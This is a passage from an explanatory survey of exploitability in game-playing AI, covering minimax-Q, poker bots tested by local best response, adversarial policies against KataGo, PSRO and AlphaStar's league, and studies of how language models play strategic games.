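Results against a different algorithm were less even. When minimax-Q attacked R-max, its average rose quickly for the first 50,000 to 100,000 rounds, while R-max was still exploring, and then fell to about 17. At that average, it scored on about one move in twelve, not much better than the one in twenty that two random players produce. Minimax-Q had learned from situations that a competent defender would never allow. By the time R-max had learned to defend, minimax-Q was exploring little, and its learning rates for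 some entries were too small to correct the mistake. WoLF-PHC also beat minimax-Q badly.

An agent can follow the minimax rule from the start and still earn well below the game value for a very long time, because the rule guarantees that value only once the agent's estimates are accurate. After four million rounds against one version of R-max, minimax-Q estimated the value of both players standing still in the opening position at 204, while the true value was 1,053.

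Some of this may be because Bab and Brafman started every entry at 0, far below the true values. They acknowledge that this may explain minimax-Q's behaviour. Littman and Bowling both started their soccer entries at 1, the most a single goal can be worth, which encourages an agent to try actions it hasn't tried before.

The second game was designed to mislead agents that explore at random and then stop. The reward in the far column was 100 in the top row and rose with each row below, up to 200 at the bottom. A random explorer tends to find the upper rewards first. The minimax strategy in the middle row is to move down, but minimax-Q attackers playing against minimax-Q defenders moved up 65% of the time. WoLF-PHC attackers moved down 94% of the time in self-play, because the steadily rising rewards guided them toward the bottom. When Bab and Brafman cut the rewards in the second and third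 rows to 100, WoLF-PHC lost this guidance. As an attacker against R-max, it then received less than the minimax value until the two converged.

The catching game sometimes moved players at random, which helped minimax-Q by putting it in situations it would otherwise have avoided. R-max still did better against it.

Overall, Bab and Brafman preferred WoLF-PHC for play against other algorithms. It usually earned more than the minimax value while R-max was still learning, because it adjusted quickly to each change in R-max's policy. It also needs much less computing time per step than the other two algorithms, although Bab and Brafman compared speeds in rounds. R-max was the easiest to tune. Its one main setting is the number of times it must see a pair of actions before it relies on its record of them, and values of 50 to 200 worked, far below what its proof requires.

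Against an R-max player that had reached the equilibrium, WoLF-PHC didn't always reach an equilibrium strategy and sometimes settled on another best response. This doesn't lower its reward while R-max keeps playing the equilibrium, but a challenger could exploit WoLF-PHC if it were frozen at that point. Bab and Brafman also point out that an adversary that knew the algorithm could play a decoy strategy until WoLF-PHC's learning had slowed down, and then switch to a best response, though they did not test this.

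### Littman's reply

Looking back in 2019, Littman accepted that separating training from testing is awkward, and that an agent that keeps adapting may be able to correct itself when it starts to overuse an action. He still thought it reasonable to want a learning algorithm to produce a good fixed policy. Researchers expect this in supervised learning and single-agent reinforcement learning, and he saw no obvious reason why games should be different. He concluded that testing frozen policies and testing agents that keep learning both have their place.

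Littman also accepted a more serious criticism of his design. An opponent in a zero-sum game has no reason to lead minimax-Q through every part of the game, so an agent trained against an uncooperative opponent could do very badly once its policy is frozen. He therefore prefers R-max's approach of counting mistakes over the agent's lifetime to either testing a frozen policy or letting the agent relearn endlessly.

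The right test depends on how people will use the agent. If many opponents can study a policy that its owner rarely updates, the relevant test is against a challenger, and an agent that relies on continued updating is a poor choice. If the agent will play one long match against another learner, its reward during the match matters more, and the evidence favours fast best-response learners, as long as the opponent isn't trying to lure them into play it can exploit.

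### How much such small games can show

A frozen policy that never randomises will lose to a good challenger in any game where the equilibrium requires randomness, however large the game is. This follows from theory, and the experiments illustrate it. The comparisons of learning speed are less secure because they depend on the size of the tables, the starting values, the learning rates and the number of steps, which each group chose differently. Minimax-Q's slow start might matter more on a large board, or much less in a program that shares what it learns between similar states.

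*Learning Team Strategies* (1998) calls the original game a "tiny" grid world and an extremely reduced version of soccer. The exact programs probably can't be rerun. When Junaso (2009), in *Littman's minimax-q learning*, asked a mailing list for code to simulate the algorithm, Littman answered that his own was unlikely to be found. Uther probably still had his, but he had written it for the classic Mac OS and thought it would be easier to rewrite than to convert. Bowling's tests show that the rules of Littman's game are simple enough for others to program it again.

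Bowling and Veloso (2003) write in *Simultaneous Adversarial Multi-Robot Learning* that researchers had so far applied this kind of learning only to games with at most hundreds of states. A robot's position and movements vary continuously, so it cannot keep a separate table entry for each situation. Bowling and Veloso therefore used GraWoLF, which keeps WoLF's rule for changing the step size but adjusts the parameters of a policy instead of a table.

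## Large games: approximate equilibria tested by trained adversaries

In Littman's soccer game, one new Q-learner was enough to expose a weak policy. In a game as large as no-limit poker or Go, nobody can compute an equilibrium strategy or the exact best response to an agent's strategy, so the agent's exploitability is unknown. A tester can still search for an opponent that beats the agent. The amount that opponent wins above the game value is a lower bound on exploitability, because the best response would win at least as much. If the search fails, either the agent is hard to exploit or the search was poor, and it can be difficult to tell which.

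### Poker programs that aim for equilibrium

Two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes, has about 10¹⁴ decision points. A program called Cepheus essentially solved it in 2015, using over 900 years of processor time and 11 terabytes of storage. In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips, and the version played in the Annual Computer Poker Competition can have more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, describe how the best programs of the time coped with this:

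1. The designers build a smaller game. They group hands of similar strength and prospects, and allow only a few bet sizes, usually fractions of the pot.
2. They approximate an equilibrium of the smaller game, usually with counterfactual regret minimization, a self-play method that tracks regret separately at each decision point.
3. During a match, the program matches its real cards and the real bets to the closest situation in the smaller game, and plays the probabilities it stored for that situation.

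The equilibrium guarantee holds only in the smaller game. In the real game, an opponent can bet amounts that the smaller game left out, or exploit the fact that the designers grouped together hands that should be played differently.

Programs that aim for equilibrium have nevertheless beaten very strong human players. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em, and their later program Pluribus beat professionals at a table of several players. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes both as superhuman. Both programs won by playing their own strategies and profiting from the professionals' mistakes, not by modelling their opponents. Pluribus did so even though the equilibrium guarantee doesn't hold with more than two players. These victories show that the strategies beat the way those professionals played, but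 not how much a best response to them would win.

### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling found a way to get a lower bound on exploitability with little computation. Their tester, called local best response, plays ordinary hands of poker against a program, but it can look up how likely the program is to take each action with any hand it might hold. The tester starts by assuming that all two-card hands that don't include its own cards are equally likely. Each time the program acts, the tester multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the program would have acted that way with it, then rescales the results to sum to one.

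The tester then chooses its own action by looking one step ahead. It assumes that the program may fold immediately, and that otherwise nobody will bet again. Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, nobody has bet in this round, and the tester has a 40% chance of winning against the program's likely hands. Checking is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 chips. If the tester bets 10, suppose the program folds half of those hands, and the tester has a 30% chance against the rest. Betting is then worth

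0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 4.5

so the tester bets. Since it plays legal poker throughout, it can't win more on average than the true best response would.

Local best response can come close to the true best response against a player who always calls. The true best response waits until all the cards are out, then bets everything if it is more likely than not to win. It bets on half the hands and wins three quarters of those bets. With stacks of 200 big blinds, it earns 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response earned 34 when it could bet at any time, because it bet too early. It earned 49 when Lisý and Bowling allowed it to bet only in the last two of the four betting rounds.

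They tested four programs from past competitions, plus a fifth that distinguished every hand but had planned for only two bet sizes, the pot and all its chips. These are the tester's winnings, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. By comparison, a player who always folds loses 750.

| Program | Tester only folds or calls | Tester can also bet the pot or everything, in the last two rounds | Tester can use 56 bet sizes, in the last two rounds |
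|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Every hand distinguished | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

After allowing for sampling error, each of the four competition programs was exploitable for more than 3,180, over four times what it would lose by always folding. In the 2016 competition, the margins between the top three programs were all below 24. Slumbot beat Act1 head to head but was more exploitable, so the match results didn't show which program was closer to equilibrium.

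The middle column uses bet sizes that the programs had nearly always planned for, so most of those losses come from grouping hands together. The program in the last row was instead vulnerable to bet sizes it hadn't planned for. A full best response restricted to the planned sizes would win only 90 from it, but the tester won 2,403 by betting other amounts. Loss limits derived from a simplified game, such as those of the restricted Nash responses, may be too low for similar reasons.

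These results describe programs from 2013 to 2016, before Libratus. The tester could also look up how the program would play every possible hand, which no opponent at the table can do.

### Opponents trained against one agent

When a game has no hidden cards, or the tester doesn't want to write a special algorithm for it, the tester can use reinforcement learning instead, freezing the agent and training a new one against it, as Littman did with his challengers. Adam Gleave and colleagues did this with simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), in contests that included a penalty shoot-out between two humanoids and sumo wrestling between humanoids or four-legged robots. The agents under attack, which the paper calls victims, had trained in pairs against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. The adversaries still found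 ways to beat them.

Those victims were not especially strong, and an adversary could often win just by causing small changes in their movements. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by playing itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead. Search is measured in visits, the number of positions examined before each move.

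The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its internal weights. It used a similar search, except that it predicted its opponent's moves with KataGo's network, whereas a self-play program uses its own. It trained first against weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, which plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. Training the adversary took 20.4 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that KataGo could pass only when doing so couldn't change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

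They trained a second adversary against this patched version. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo is usually more than 99% sure of winning until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it. These are the adversary's results against KataGo with different amounts of search:

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's wins |
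|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on an expensive home computer, so more search is not a practical defence. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the game is roughly even between perfect players, the adversary's 97.3% win rate means KataGo's exploitability was at least about 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.

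Training this adversary took 2,223 days of processor time, 14% of the amount used to train KataGo. It plays Go so badly that even amateurs beat it, but people can copy its strategy. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

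The problem was not limited to KataGo. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues separately beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90% of games without search and 65% with 800 visits.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 KataGo network using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the new networks for another 1,155 processor days. Still using a version of the ring attack, it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and 17.5% with 100,000.

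Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of repair, starting with the developers' own:

- **Training on attack positions.** By the end of 2023, KataGo had more than twice as much of this training as the May 2023 network. A new ring adversary beat it in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another adversary, trained with 6% of the victim's computation, found a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and a rule against repeating positions prevents it from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits. The developers added both attacks to the training positions, but a third adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.
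- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an adversary, then the adversary against the improved KataGo, and so on for nine rounds. In each round of defence, 18% of the games were against the latest adversary. The final KataGo beat the adversaries from the first eight rounds, but the ninth still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary that had never seen the intermediate versions won 81% at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the defender's training computation.
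- **A different network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might have trouble recognising large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program of professional strength with a vision transformer instead, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The ring attack beat it too.

Tseng and colleagues count 64 visits as enough for superhuman play, so all of these victims were superhuman in ordinary games. The repairs made attacks harder, especially against a KataGo that searched deeply. But KataGo learned to recognise particular rings, not a rule that covered all of them. Changing the size of the ring, or the stones inside it, could beat it again, although a human player would find the variations about equally easy to handle. As of mid-2024, none of the repairs had stopped a newly trained adversary.

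### Why self-play can miss a weakness

In the simplest kind of self-play, an agent trains against the latest version of itself. In rock-paper-scissors, such an agent beats its predecessor every time as it cycles through the three actions, but its exploitability never falls below 1. In a larger game, an agent can become much more skilled while still cycling in this way. It can also forget how to beat strategies it no longer meets.

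Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that real games such as Go become less like rock-paper-scissors as the players improve. The results against KataGo are evidence against relying on this, because KataGo beats human professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary.

In theory, averaging over past strategies, as fictitious play does, removes the endless cycle. In practice, an agent must also find the strategies to average over. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing against an identical opponent discourages exploration. If neither copy of KataGo tries to capture a large ring, neither loses a game that way, so nothing in training corrects the network's evaluation. The poker program Orange had the same problem in self-play.

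### Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

The double oracle method avoids the cycle by keeping every best response it finds. It starts with one or a few actions for each player and repeats three steps:

1. Find an equilibrium of the game in which the players can use only the actions collected so far.
2. For each player, find the best response to the other's equilibrium strategy, choosing from all the actions in the full game.
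3. Add the new best responses to the collection. If neither earns more than the equilibrium does, stop.

In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock for both players, it needs three rounds:

| Round | Actions collected | Equilibrium among them | Best response in the full game | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing earns more than 0 | 0 |

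When the method stops, no action in the full game beats the current strategies, so they are an equilibrium of the full game. It must eventually stop because a finite game has a limited number of actions to add. If the equilibrium uses only a few of a game's thousands of actions, the method may find it long before adding them all. But exploitability does not always fall gradually. In this example it is still 1 after the second round, so an agent that ran out of time there would have been no safer than one that always played rock.

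*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended this idea to games too large for exact best responses, in a method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). The collection now contains whole policies, usually neural networks, beginning with one that plays at random. In each round, simulated games between the policies fill in a payoff table, and a solver uses the table to choose a mixture of the policies. Deep reinforcement learning then trains a new policy against this mixture, which stays fixed during training.

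PSRO reduces to several older methods, depending on the mixture. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives the simple self-play that cycles, weighting all past policies equally gives a form of fictitious play, and using the equilibrium of the payoff table gives double oracle.

The table grows quickly, since 100 policies for each of two players make 10,000 pairings to simulate, and a third player with 100 policies would raise that to a million combinations. A more serious limitation is that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a best response. If it fails to find a policy that beats the current mixture, the method stops just as it would at a true equilibrium, so a weakness like KataGo's ring could remain because no learner discovered it.

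Wang and colleagues suggest that population-based methods, including PSRO, may be more robust than self-play but would require more computation. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) cites related work on air combat between drones and on red-teaming language models. Researchers are still developing the approach, as in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026).

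### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, used a population of this kind in 2019. Its league keeps frozen copies of past agents, so a strategy that has fallen out of use can still punish an agent that forgets how to beat it. Three kinds of agent train in the league:

- Main agents play against one another and against the frozen copies, meeting the copies that beat them more often. They are the agents the designers intend to use.
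- Main exploiters train mainly against the current main agents, looking for weaknesses in them.
- League exploiters train against the whole league, looking for strategies that beat everyone in it.

An exploiter that beats the current main agent is useful even if it loses to almost everyone else, because the main agent will learn to defend against it. The adversary that captures KataGo's rings would make a good exploiter for the same reason.

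AlphaStar rivalled top professional players. Its main agent has to learn one policy that does well against all the agents in the league. The league doesn't calculate an equilibrium at each step as double oracle does. This training makes the main agent harder to exploit with strategies found in the league, but doesn't guarantee that it will do well against strategies that no exploiter discovered.

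### Training against an exploiter

Nash-DQN-Exploiter, from *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (2022), adds an exploiter to a neural-network version of minimax-Q. The main network estimates Q(s, a, o), and the algorithm solves the resulting matrix game in each state. A second network, the exploiter, estimates the returns when the agent keeps its current policy and the opponent plays a best response to it. During training, the agent plays the equilibrium mixture computed from the main network, and the opponent plays the best action against that mixture according to the exploiter network. Sometimes both act at random to explore.

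Consider again the state from the minimax-Q example, where the agent plays up or down and the opponent plays left or right. The main network estimates 2 for up against left, −1 for up against right, −1 for down against left and 1 for down against right. The agent therefore plays up 40% of the time and values the state at 0.2. Suppose the exploiter's network agrees on everything except down against right, which it estimates at 0.5, because it knows a good reply to what the agent does afterwards. Against this mixture, the exploiter expects the agent to earn

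- 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.2 if it plays left
- 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.1 if it plays right

The exploiter plays right and uses −0.1 as the value of this state in its own updates. The main network's update still uses 0.2, but the data changes because the agent now spends more time in the situations that follow right. If the estimate of 1 was too high, the main network will probably correct it. The difference between the two values, 0.3, is a rough estimate of how exploitable the agent is from this state, if both networks are accurate.

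An exploiter helps with a weakness of minimax-Q, which learns nothing about replies that its opponent never uses. The exploiter is trained to find the replies that hurt the agent most, but it is a neural network and is not guaranteed to find the best response. Ding's Princeton doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), covers this method along with self-play, fictitious self-play and double oracle, and tests how exploitable trained agents are in fighting video games.

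### Language models as players

Large language models learn mainly from text, and most of their training doesn't involve finding the equilibrium of any particular game. However, they can look for patterns in an opponent's play from the record of a match, without further training. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this in rock-paper-scissors. Four models each played 20 games of 300 rounds against each of 15 simple programs, a total of 90,000 choices per model. The study compared them with 411 people who had played the same programs. A player gained 3 points for a win and lost 1 point for a loss, so the game wasn't zero-sum, but the equilibrium was still to play each move one third of the time.

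Some of the programs followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's previous move. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often against these programs than people did, mostly because they found the pattern sooner. The people who kept playing reached similar win rates. No player could exploit the most complicated pattern. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open model, got worse as the game went on, perhaps because it couldn't use a long record.

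Other programs adapted by looking for patterns in the player's moves and countering the move they predicted. Against the two hardest, people and GPT OSS 120B won less than the one third of rounds that random play would win, while the other three models won only slightly more than a third. That is a good result for a player under attack, but these programs were also predictable, and a player who worked out their rule could have beaten them.

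To explain the differences, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues used an automated search to write short programs that predict each player's choices. The best simple program for people kept a single count of how often the opponent had played each move, much as fictitious play does. The programs for the two Gemini models kept separate counts for each previous move, and the program for GPT 5.1 kept an even larger table. None of the programs allowed for an opponent modelling the player in return, which may be why even the strongest models gained so little against the adaptive programs. The programs fit the data well, but this doesn't prove that the models reason this way.

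Poker is a harder test because cards are hidden and luck obscures the results. In *Game Arena*, ten models available in February 2026 played two-player no-limit hold'em. Each pair played 20,000 hands, for 900,000 in all. The hands were grouped into sessions of 100. Models could see the full record of the session, and both players' cards were revealed after every hand. Each pair played every set of deals twice, with the seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck. The instructions told the models to play close to equilibrium and deviate only to exploit the opponent.

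GPT-5.2 won the most, at 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, and had a winning record against every other model. GPT-5 mini lost 94.9, more than the 75 it would have lost by folding every hand. It raised with 98% of its hands when it acted first, which hurt its results because it played badly afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro Preview lost 15.2 and had the opposite fault, folding 44% of the time when an opponent raised its big blind.

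Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues designed the sessions to measure adaptation, but they didn't run the same matches without the record, so it is unclear from the winnings how much of a model's success came from modelling its opponents. A model can also raise its total winnings by beating weak players heavily. Grok 4 finished third with a winning record in only three of its nine pairings, helped by winning 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini. As with StratFormer, the tests include no opponent trained against the models, so their exploitability is unknown.

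*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) compared GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 with a poker program that plays close to equilibrium. The models had improved, but GPT-5.3 raised and folded its opening hands with the wrong frequencies. The paper judged the models likely to be highly exploitable because their decisions are so deterministic that an opponent can infer their cards from their bets.

Foster's *Do Language Models Mix?* (November 2026) measured this predictability directly. Six models played a single round of matching pennies, with no feedback and no repeated opponent. In the basic version, the winner got twice as much as the loser, and the equilibrium was to choose each side half the time. In other versions, Foster raised the matcher's prize for winning on one side. This should not change the matcher's own equilibrium mixture, which depends on the other player's prizes. Yet with that prize quadrupled,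 the models chose that side in 95% to 99.7% of their replies when they could reason first. People in an earlier experiment chose it 96% of the time.

In the basic version, the models chose each side about half the time overall, but they weren't randomizing evenly. Gemma 4, for example, chose whichever option the instructions listed first in all 1,440 of its replies as the matcher. Its average came out at 50% because Foster had varied the order, and an opponent who knew the order could have predicted every choice. Some models worked out the correct mixture in their reasoning and then picked one action anyway.

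Seeing their past choices didn't make the models choose randomly either. In a separate task without an opponent, Foster told them to choose between two letters with equal probability, ten times in a row. Gemma 4 chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 of its sequences, whereas fair coin tosses would split evenly in about 12. Five of the six models switched letters between 80% and 99% of the time. In a repeated game, an opponent could do very well just by expecting a switch.

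A random-number tool largely fixed this problem. When Foster gave the models both the probabilities and the tool, their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. But in matching pennies the models had to decide when to use the tool and with what probabilities. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of its decisions in the basic version, but only 7% when one prize was larger.

To measure how much an opponent could gain, Foster split each model's replies in half at random. He used one half to choose the opponent's best single action and the other half to measure what that action would earn, so that chance patterns wouldn't inflate the result. Even when the models had the tool, the opponent earned between 4% and 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, whose choices with the tool came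 closest to the equilibrium frequencies, the gain was not distinguishable from zero.

Copies of a model may share the same habits, so an opponent could learn them from one copy and use them against another. Foster's opponent was a calculation on recorded choices, and he leaves open whether opponents that adapt during play would learn to exploit these habits.
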